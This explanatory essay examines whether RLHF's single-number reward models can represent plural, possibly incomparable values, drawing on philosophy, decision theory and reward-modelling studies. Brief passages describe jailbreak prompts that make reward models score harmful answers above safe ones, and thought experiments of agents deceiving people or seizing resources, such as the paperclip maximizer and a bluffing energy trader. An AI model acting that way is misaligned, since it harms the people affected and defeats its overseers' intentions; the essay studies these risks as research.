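# Scalar reward models and plural values: what is lost when training reduces several values to one number

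## Plural values, hard choices and the single reward number

A reward model scores text so that developers can train a second model, usually a chat assistant, to write text that scores higher. In the standard design the score is a single real number, called a scalar reward. The people whose judgments go into that number care whether an answer is true, whether it helps, whether it endangers anyone and whether it exposes somebody's private affairs. The score combines all these concerns on one scale. Philosophers have long asked whether values can be put on one scale without distortion. In decision theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern specified precisely what conditions must hold for one number per option to be enough.

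### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning gives a model a score, or reward, for each output and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a chat assistant, the score ought to reflect what people want, but paying people to grade every output would cost too much. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this by having an AI model supply the reward and asking people only for the judgments needed to train that model.

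*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the process in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate responses that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

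Most of what matters here happens in the middle stage. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a process in which a worker reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, generally under detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritize. Some developers collect ratings or longer rankings instead, but often reduce these to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, which discards how far apart the two were. The reward model can be a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by a single output, and training widens the gap between the chosen response's score and the rejected one's. In the last stage, the reward model scores each finished response once. The usual training objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

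Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO still assigns each response a single number. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes DPO's implicit reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one.

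A worker who picks a blunt, accurate answer over a tactful, slightly misleading one has weighed honesty against kindness, but the data record only the choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that preference data generally force people to choose, with no option to mark two answers as "incomparable", and calls the current alignment procedure flawed from the start for that reason. Adding a button for ties would not resolve the objection, because saying that two answers are equally good is different from saying that neither is better and they are not equal either. The objection holds only if two answers are sometimes incomparable, and philosophers disagree about whether that ever happens.

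### A unit, a ranking and a rate of exchange

People who object that one number cannot hold several values usually fail to distinguish three claims: that values share a unit of measurement, that a complete ranking of options exists, and that a chooser's behaviour implies exchange rates between values. Some of these claims can be true when others are false.

Commensuration means putting different values on one common scale. Values are incommensurable if they share no unit, but they may still be comparable. Greek mathematicians, who lacked irrational numbers, had no common measure for the side and diagonal of a square, yet they could see that the diagonal was longer. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a moral example in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Even if justice and mercy share no unit, a state policy of proportional punishment clearly does more for the state's political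 legitimacy than a parking officer's merciful decision not to write somebody a ticket. As Chang remarks in the *Introduction* to the 1997 volume *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, one option can be morally better than another without being better "by 2.34 units".

The example depends on the phrase about legitimacy. Chang holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which may be just a list of the considerations that matter. A worker asked to pick "the better response" also needs such a respect, and in RLHF the written instructions supply it.

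*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a fruit stall to show how exchange rates arise from behaviour. A consumer buys three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges would have cost the same. Economists record this as a preference for the first bundle and give it the higher number. If the same consumer is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven, then two apples trade for three oranges over that range. The rate summarizes the consumer's choices and does not measure a substance that apples and oranges share. It exists only where the consumer is indifferent, so a consumer who neither prefers one bundle nor finds them equal has no rate there.

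A machine that must always choose behaves as if it had a rate for trading one value against another. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car's planner, which selects a path by minimizing a weighted sum of terms such as safety, comfort and progress. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, for practical reasons, and on Wang's account no one defends them as an ethical judgment about risk. The weights still determine how much safety the car gives up for a given gain in comfort.

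An exchange rate between values also need not be the same everywhere. David Wiggins, quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, counts two values as incommensurable when there is "no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations where they meet. This is a problem for a weighted sum with fixed weights. It is less clearly a problem for a learned reward model, which takes the whole prompt and response as input and could in principle give privacy a large weight in one conversation and a small weight in the next. A defender of scalar rewards therefore doesn't need a unit of value or a constant exchange rate, but does need a complete ranking, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

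### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument against a complete ranking has three premises. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with two specific careers, one as a corporate lawyer (A) and one as a philosopher (B), described so that neither seems better. A+ is the same legal career with $1,000 more.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
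3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, and A+ would be better than B.

None of "better", "worse" and "equally good" then holds between the two careers. No scalar reward can reproduce this pattern. If neither of the scores r(A) and r(B) is higher, they are equal, and any improvement that raises A's score at all puts it above B's. Suppose a worried user asks an assistant why a friend has gone silent. One reply explains how to look through the friend's accounts, and another protects the friend's privacy but offers less help. If a reader finds neither reply better, correcting a clumsy sentence in the first is unlikely to settle the matter. But a reward model that had scored the two replies equally would rank the first higher once the correction raised its score.

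The argument predates the debate about AI by decades. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work from 1954 and a version in 1958 work by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in 1986, using a choice between life as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

The argument depends on premises 1 and 3, which are judgments about hard cases, and people could be wrong about hard cases. Chang first answers with a case where error is less likely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. People can judge with authority which drink tastes better to them, but they lack that authority about careers. A sceptic could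 accept the conclusion about drinks but reject it for anything more important, so Chang adds an abstract version. It starts with a career that is clearly worse than the philosopher's and raises its salary a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. If a single dollar never turns a worse career into a better one, then some career along the way is neither worse nor better than the philosopher's. That career cannot be exactly equal to the philosopher's, since fifty cents more would then make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two careers are only a dollar apart.

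This argument looks much like the paradox of the heap, in which adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that the argument depends on it.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability, parity

One response to hard cases is that a true ranking exists but people do not know it. Donald Regan holds that of any two sufficiently well-specified things, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Chang objects that this view implies people are systematically mistaken but does not explain why. Members of an appointments committee who have read everything two candidates wrote, and argued about it at length, seem to have positive evidence that neither is more talented, rather than merely lacking evidence that one is.

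Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, offer a newer defence of complete comparability that starts from language. They argue that every genuine comparative obeys one rule: if two things can be assessed for some quality at all, then one is at least as good, tall or beautiful as the other. They think that universally accepted patterns of inference depend on this rule. One set of their arguments uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to those arguments and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable. The dispute is too recent to treat complete comparability as refuted.

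John Broome explains hard cases as vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle", which says that if it is more true that x is better than y than that y is better than x, then x simply is better. This treats comparing values like weighing things on a pair of scales, where the slightest tilt decides. Chang replies that the comparison with scales is persuasive only if goodness comes in units, as weight does, which is a large assumption to make about every value. The principle has also attracted many counterexamples. The vagueness account can still be defended without it on grounds of economy, because everyone already accepts that some words are vague, and a theory that explains hard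 cases by vagueness alone has to posit less.

Raz's own reading is incomparability. On the usual definition, two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and Raz thinks this is simply true of some pairs. On his view, either choice is then rationally permissible. Others find this more alarming, because if a justified choice has to rest on a comparison, there is no basis for a justified choice between incomparable options.

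Chang is among those who hold that justified choice depends on comparison, and proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two options on a par are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. To argue for parity, Chang assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors below Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, ending with a hopeless one named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, being far more creative. If so small a change in one respect can never turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics have asked whether this, too, is a heap paradox, and the suspicion is harder to dismiss here because the argument repeats one small step to reach a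 surprising conclusion. James Griffin and Derek Parfit defended a related idea, "rough equality", without the line of sculptors.

These readings have different consequences for a reward model. If hard cases come from ignorance, a correct ranking exists, and a wrong score is an ordinary error that more or better data might reduce. If they come from vagueness, several rankings fit the meaning of "better" equally well, and the score reflects only one of them. If they come from incomparability or parity, no score is right, and more data will not help. Wang reports that the ignorance view is a minority position and that most philosophers in the field think the difficulty lies in the values themselves. The case against single scores does not depend on which of the other readings is correct, because on all of them two scores imply a definite relation (higher, lower or the same) where no such relation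 definitely holds.

### What licenses a single number

Decision theorists approach the matter from the other end, by asking what preferences must be like for one number per option to represent them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the standard answer, and Lambert and colleagues describe it as the theory that gives designers licence to build a single reward function at all. It concerns gambles, also called lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state its four axioms formally. In words:

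- Completeness: of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the first gamble is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is preferable.
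- Continuity: for a best, a middle and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a way to assign each outcome o a number u(o) such that the chooser always ranks gambles by their average number, weighted by probability:

$$u(p)=\sum_{o}p(o)\,u(o).$$

The numbers are unique up to scale and zero point. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, changes nothing, just like switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can therefore meaningfully say that the step from C to B is twice the step from B to A, but not that one option has twice the utility of another.

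The theorem does not require values such as justice and mercy to share a unit. Chang holds that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, because the theory presupposes a cardinal measure of how good or preferable options are. That seems backwards, at least for this theorem, which starts from preferences between gambles and constructs the measure from them. A person with no common unit for honesty and kindness might still satisfy every axiom. But people with several values may not satisfy all of them, and the axioms in doubt are Completeness and Continuity.

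The small-improvement argument attacks completeness, but defenders of completeness can point to a problem with giving it up. Suppose a musician is offered a legal career that is not worse than their present musical one, and switches. They are then offered a slightly worse version of their original musical career, which is not worse than the legal one, and switch again. Each switch seemed permissible, yet the musician ends up with a worse version of their original life. Broome replies that this is not irrational if the chooser disowns the earlier decision. Chang thinks that choosing between options on a par can create a commitment, which gives the chooser a reason not to switch again. Both replies require the chooser to keep track of past choices, which is demanding for a machine but far from impossible.

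Continuity fails for a different reason. Suppose a developer considers helping someone make a nerve agent so bad that a better answer to an ordinary question never justifies any chance of it, however small. A mediocre answer then beats every gamble between an excellent answer and the catastrophe, unless the chance of catastrophe is zero, in which case the excellent answer wins. Continuity requires some probability at which the mediocre answer and the gamble are equally good, and here there is none. Shakerinava and colleagues use an "infinitely bad" outcome like this to show how Continuity breaks, and they attribute the sufficiency of a single number to Continuity. Without it, according to a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, one may need a list of numbers compared in order.

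Even a very large penalty for catastrophe lets a system risk one for a small gain if the chance is low enough. Suppose the excellent answer scores 10, the mediocre one 9 and the catastrophe minus one million. A system that maximizes its average score will risk the catastrophe to gain one point whenever its chance is below one in 1,000,010. Some people will find that sensible, since anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk of death for a modest benefit. Others will say a safety rule should forbid exactly this trade. Both sides can accept a complete ranking, so doubts about Continuity and doubts about Completeness call for different remedies.

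RLHF does not test either axiom. Workers compare finished responses, not gambles, and the spacing between scores comes from a statistical model of choice, usually the Bradley–Terry model. The method therefore assumes, rather than shows, that a single number can represent the values of the people who supplied the comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that reward learning suits only narrow tasks and settings in which people accept having their values put on one scale. That may be too strict, since a ranking can be useful for many purposes without a unit, but it rightly places the burden of justification on whoever merges the values.

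### Four questions for any system that merges values

A training method can depart from a single reward number in several ways, but a method with two or even nineteen scores may still behave like a method with one. A reader can distinguish these cases by asking four questions.

1. Can a gain in one value compensate for a loss in another? If enough helpfulness always makes up for some loss of privacy, the system has an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone wrote it down.
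2. Can the system report that neither option is better and they are not equal? A tie is not such a report. The test is to improve one of the options slightly and see whether it now wins.
3. Where is the merge point, the step in training or choice at which separate scores become one number or one ranking? It may come as early as a worker's pick between two responses or as late as the moment when the finished system acts.
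4. Can one value's score be read and revised separately? A developer who finds the assistant careless with private information would like to see that in a privacy score, and to correct it without disturbing how the system scores honesty.

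## One reward model trained on pairwise comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is the standard early example of training against a single reward model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, so nine ranked responses gave 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

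The contractors sometimes had to choose between values, for example when a user asked for something harmful. The team put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what it really cared about. In this design, the values are combined when a contractor picks the better response, and the written instructions help determine how much each value counts. Since the reward model has only one output, a developer who later wants more weight on harmlessness has no harmlessness score to adjust and would need new comparisons made under new instructions.

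Even so, InstructGPT improved on several values at once. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on a single score can therefore promote more than one value, and the dispute is about what happens when values conflict.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the pairwise method is still the dominant way to train reward models. The labels may now come from a carefully prompted language model instead of a person, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Many developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. In *Rufus-Air*, an Amazon training recipe, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) run most of the checkable stages first and finish with RLHF against an open reward model. They use RLHF because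 no program can check the quality of open-ended writing, and they put it last because a preference reward is easy to game. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

### What a reward gap measures

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses, it sets the probability that a rater prefers the first at

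$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here r is the reward model's score. Training minimizes the average of the following loss over all comparisons, where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher and close to zero when the chosen one scores much higher. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which language model is optimal.

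The difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a rater will choose the first. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, a perfectly fitted model gives a difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 95% of raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and 60% prefer a reply that protects somebody's privacy to one that violates it. The difference is ln 19, or 2.94, for spelling and ln 1.5, or 0.41, for privacy. The model penalizes the spelling mistake about seven times as much as the breach of privacy because almost all raters agree about spelling.

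Agreement is probably a poor measure of importance when comparisons involve different values, because people can agree completely about something trivial and disagree about something serious. It is a much more plausible measure when one person makes noisy judgments of a single quality, such as which of two weights is heavier, since people may choose more consistently when more is at stake.

The size of the gap matters because the next stage of training uses it. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

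$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the correctly spelt reply over the misspelt one by 19, but the odds of the private reply over the exposing one by only 1.5. Halving β squares both factors, to 361 and 2.25. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

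### Fitting the small-improvement case

No single score can reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement argument, but a developer can still try to fit one with the Bradley–Terry model. In the example of the worried user whose friend has gone silent, reply A helps the user look through the friend's accounts, and reply B protects the friend's privacy. A+ is A with its clumsy sentence corrected. Raters compare each pair equally often. They prefer A+ to A by 80 to 20, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B.

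Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive a condition that makes the best fit easy to find. When each response can have any score, the best scores make its predicted wins, added up over its rivals, equal its actual wins. A+ has 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 wins, B has 1.0 and A has 0.7. B must therefore sit exactly midway, with A+ some distance s above it and A the same distance below. The condition for A+ is

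$$\sigma(s)+\sigma(2s)=1.3,$$

which gives s ≈ 0.42.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Best fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 80% | 70% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 60% |
| B over A | 50% | 60% |

The fitted reward model scores A+ above B and B above A, although the data show neither preference, and it weakens the one clear preference the data do show. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct this. Training the language model on these rewards then amplifies the false preference for A+ over B. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of A+ relative to B by about 65.

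These figures do not prove that the replies are incomparable, because raters who each have a complete ranking could produce the same totals. Half might prefer B to both versions of A, and the other half might prefer both versions of A to B. In either case, the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the figures, because it requires differences in score to add up. If raters split evenly between A and B, and between B and A+, the model must predict an even split between A and A+ too.

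### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions the rater had, or which value the rater was thinking about. Disagreement among raters is one kind of hidden context. The paper proves that a reward model that does not account for hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that a rater prefers a given response to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

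This rule can overturn a majority. The spelling and privacy example can be extended to three replies. The careless reply has a spelling mistake and reveals someone's private affairs. The polished reply corrects the mistake but still reveals them, and the discreet reply has the mistake but protects them. If 95% of raters prefer polished to careless, and 60% prefer discreet to each of the others, discreet wins both its contests, but its vote shares add up to only 1.2. Those of polished add up to 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35, so the reward model ranks it first. The model predicts that 56% of raters would choose polished over discreet, but 60% choose discreet.

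In these scores, better spelling makes up for a loss of privacy, at a rate nobody chose. The rate also depends on which other responses the developer included, because without the careless reply, the discreet one would score highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, which is that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of others. This matters in practice because language models easily produce paraphrases.

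Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families, but a minority badly need the information. Comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much is at stake for them, so the reward model learns to favour leaving the grant out. No method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so average benefit is not an obviously safe target.

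The same problem arises when developers combine data about different values. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains one set of comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness and another in which they judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

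| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise, and a user can exploit it by making a harmful answer look helpful enough. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each response, then ranked responses by the low end of their ranges. In one version, the jailbreak figure fell to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. A developer can use the range as a warning that raters' standards conflict, but the final ranking still uses one number per response.

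In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the two values inside such models. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialized ones, and even when they ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero. Nearly half the neurons associated with each value were also associated with the other. A developer who wants to read or correct one value therefore has neither a separate score for it nor a cleanly separate part of the network to examine. The models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so larger models may separate the values more.

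### Learning the comparisons instead of a score

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the assumption that one reward determines people's preferences a strong structural restriction. Developers can drop this assumption by training a model that takes two responses and predicts which one a rater would choose. This preference model does not have to score each response, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

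Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input, can represent all three majorities.

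Halpern and colleagues describe a method, called Nash learning from human feedback, for training a language model on such predictions. It looks for the mix of responses whose lowest win rate against any alternative is as high as possible. In the case of the silent friend, this rule preserves the small-improvement pattern, because it excludes A, which A+ beats, and allows any mix of A+ and B.

That is a real but limited advantage over a single score, and it shows that the distortion comes partly from the fitting method. Each prediction still combines privacy, usefulness and everything else that influenced the rater, so nobody can revise one value separately. A predicted 50% may mean that raters are indifferent, disagree, or find the replies incomparable.

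### What a recorded choice leaves out

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a reward model trained on many people's preferences has to put incommensurable values on a common scale, and that it does so by counting how many people prefer each option. Spizzirri calls the result arbitrary commensuration "laundered through statistics". The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On Spizzirri's view, changing the weight given to each value would not help, because no weighting is correct.

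The objection to counting how many people prefer each option is well founded, and the Borda result makes it precise. Spizzirri's philosophical argument is less secure. It infers from the lack of a common measure that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Options can be ranked completely without a common unit, so the argument also needs the claim that some options are incomparable.

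*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that a record of the preference omits the reasons. One rater may choose the discreet reply because exposing a friend would be a betrayal, and another may choose it because it is shorter. Both choices look the same in the data. A reward model trained on enough such choices could learn to reward brevity, and would then fail to protect privacy in a long reply. The usual statistical model also assumes that people pursue a single utility and treats departures from its predictions as noise, though a departure may reflect a second value.

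As a remedy, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an assistant with standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. Wang replies that such standards can themselves produce hard choices. For example, a good assistant should be both candid and discreet, but a description of its role will not always settle which matters more.

Wang also points out that a single choice gives little information about why someone made it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may find the cities incomparable and pick arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and formed a preference by thinking it over. A reward model receives the same label in all three cases. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would help much, since respondents would have to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and indifference,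 which takes careful conceptual work.

That practical doubt may be too pessimistic, because a developer could ask the same person to compare A with B and, later, A+ with B. Someone who is indifferent between A and B but prefers A+ to A should now choose A+, whereas someone who finds A and B incomparable and picks arbitrarily will often choose B. People can take this test without knowing the word "incomparable". Lapses of attention would make the results less clear, and the developer would need to collect these repeated comparisons deliberately. In a related finding, Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split between strong opposing views, but that two comparisons per person can under mild conditions.

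### The reply from overall comparison

A defender of single scores can answer the charge of commensuration by arguing that separate scores require more of it. A contractor who picks the better of two responses for a stated purpose makes one overall judgment, without measuring honesty or privacy in any unit. A developer who keeps separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness must later decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

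A recent system from Alibaba lends this reply some support. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize scalar reward models for compressing many-sided preferences into "a single opaque score". In their system, a language model compares two responses on several criteria, gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each, and the verdicts are combined in a weighted average. The weights are explicit exchange rates between criteria. Developers can inspect and edit them, unlike the rates inside a trained reward model, but the system still relies on commensuration.

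The reply is right that a reward model needs no unit of value. This answers the objection that a single score must treat honesty and privacy as amounts of the same thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise advises developers to judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons rather than read its raw score as an absolute utility.

It does not cover every dataset, however. No HH-RLHF rater weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, because raters were told to judge one or the other. Training combined the two sets of judgments through something close to a Borda count. Tanwar and Atanasova note that in October 2026 people were still downloading this dataset more than 28,000 times a month.

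When raters do make an overall comparison, the reply still assumes Completeness, because a forced choice records a winner even if the rater found neither option better. Exchange rates between values also remain, even if they vary from one conversation to the next, so a large enough gain in usefulness can still outweigh a loss of privacy.

The reply also justifies only a ranking, while reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. A developer who sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one would need only the order. Training with the KL penalty multiplies probabilities by the exponential of the reward, so a gap of 2.94 shifts the odds between two responses much more than a gap of 0.41. An overall comparison shows which response a rater preferred, but it does not justify giving agreement about spelling seven times the weight of a divided judgment about privacy.

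### How far reward models differ

If comparisons determined the exchange rates between values, reward models with similar training should favour much the same things. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models that did well on a common benchmark. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer.

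Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope", and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and placed many fragments of computer code near the bottom. The rankings correlated positively across all ten models, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. Several words for minority groups also scored very low, perhaps because they appear often in the rejected examples that developers use to teach harmlessness.

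Christian and colleagues also found that the choice of base model, the language model on which a reward model is built, helped explain the differences even after they accounted for benchmark rank. Some of a reward model's preferences therefore seem to come from the text its base model learned from, before any rater compared two responses. One-word answers are an artificial test, though, and a model that scores "freedom" above "love" may still score ordinary replies well.

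## The dispute over whether a scalar reward is enough

Reinforcement learning used single-number rewards long before anyone trained a chat assistant, and some leading researchers think one number is enough for any goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected total of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, added the hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich environment. This second hypothesis is about which abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal, rather than which goals a number can express.

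Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number cannot account for all of intelligence. They also argued that even if it could, building a highly capable AI around one number would create unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

### Intelligence from one number

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. To succeed, it has to recognize good nuts, remember where it stored them and mislead other animals about the location. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and discovered new opening sequences. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but say that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They treat multi-objective learning as a special case.

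Vamplew and colleagues reply that a method that handles lists of rewards also handles single numbers, since a single number is a list with one entry, but the reverse does not hold. They also argue from biology that although evolution selects for reproduction alone, the animals it produces respond separately to hunger, thirst, pain and company. One region of the human brain may value these things on a common scale, but their relative values change with circumstances. For example, a person values food more when hungry.

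The biological evidence against the reward-is-enough hypothesis is weaker than it first appears. A scalar reward can depend on the agent's situation, so it can be higher for food when the agent is hungry. Evolution could even support the hypothesis, since selection by a single criterion produced animals with many drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop internal rewards, but think designers would do better to build in several from the start. They may be right about design, but the hypothesis could still be true because it is about what a single reward could produce.

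The argument about changing goals is better. An agent that has seen the separate scores can learn about several sets of priorities at once and switch when its instructions change. If it had seen only the totals, it could not tell what it would have earned if one score had counted for more.

### The argument about safety

To show how much ability a simple reward might produce, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to navigate to beaches, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. In their more everyday example, software that trades electricity for a household could lower the bill by bluffing in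 the market.

These examples show the danger of a reward that leaves things out. A second score for seashells would not make the pebble collector any safer, and a single number could include a penalty for bluffing. A stronger argument in the same paper is that rewards need to be corrected, because people disagree about ethics, change their priorities and rarely specify a reward correctly at the first attempt. The engineers who build a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for its use, so somebody else needs to see how the car trades travel time against risk, which a single total hides even when it includes everything that matters.

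### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector reward, which is a list with a separate number for each objective. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one point on the front to another always lowers the score on at least one objective.

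Suppose again that a worried user asks an assistant why a friend has gone silent. The assistant could explain how to get into the friend's accounts, suggest asking a mutual acquaintance, or decline to help.

| Reply | Usefulness | Privacy | Equal-weight average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the accounts | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask an acquaintance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decline | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

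All three replies, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on usefulness and privacy, are on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum selects the compromise. If usefulness has weight w and privacy has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w), and either the first or the last is always at least 5. A compromise scoring (6, 6) would be selected for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, but (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes, and weighted sums never select such a point. Vamplew and colleagues cite this limit against the claim that weighted combinations are good enough.

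Maximizing the lower of the two scores selects the compromise. But the lower score is also a single number, so a developer could compute it for each reply and train on it as an ordinary reward. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but not against other scalar rewards, including learned reward models.

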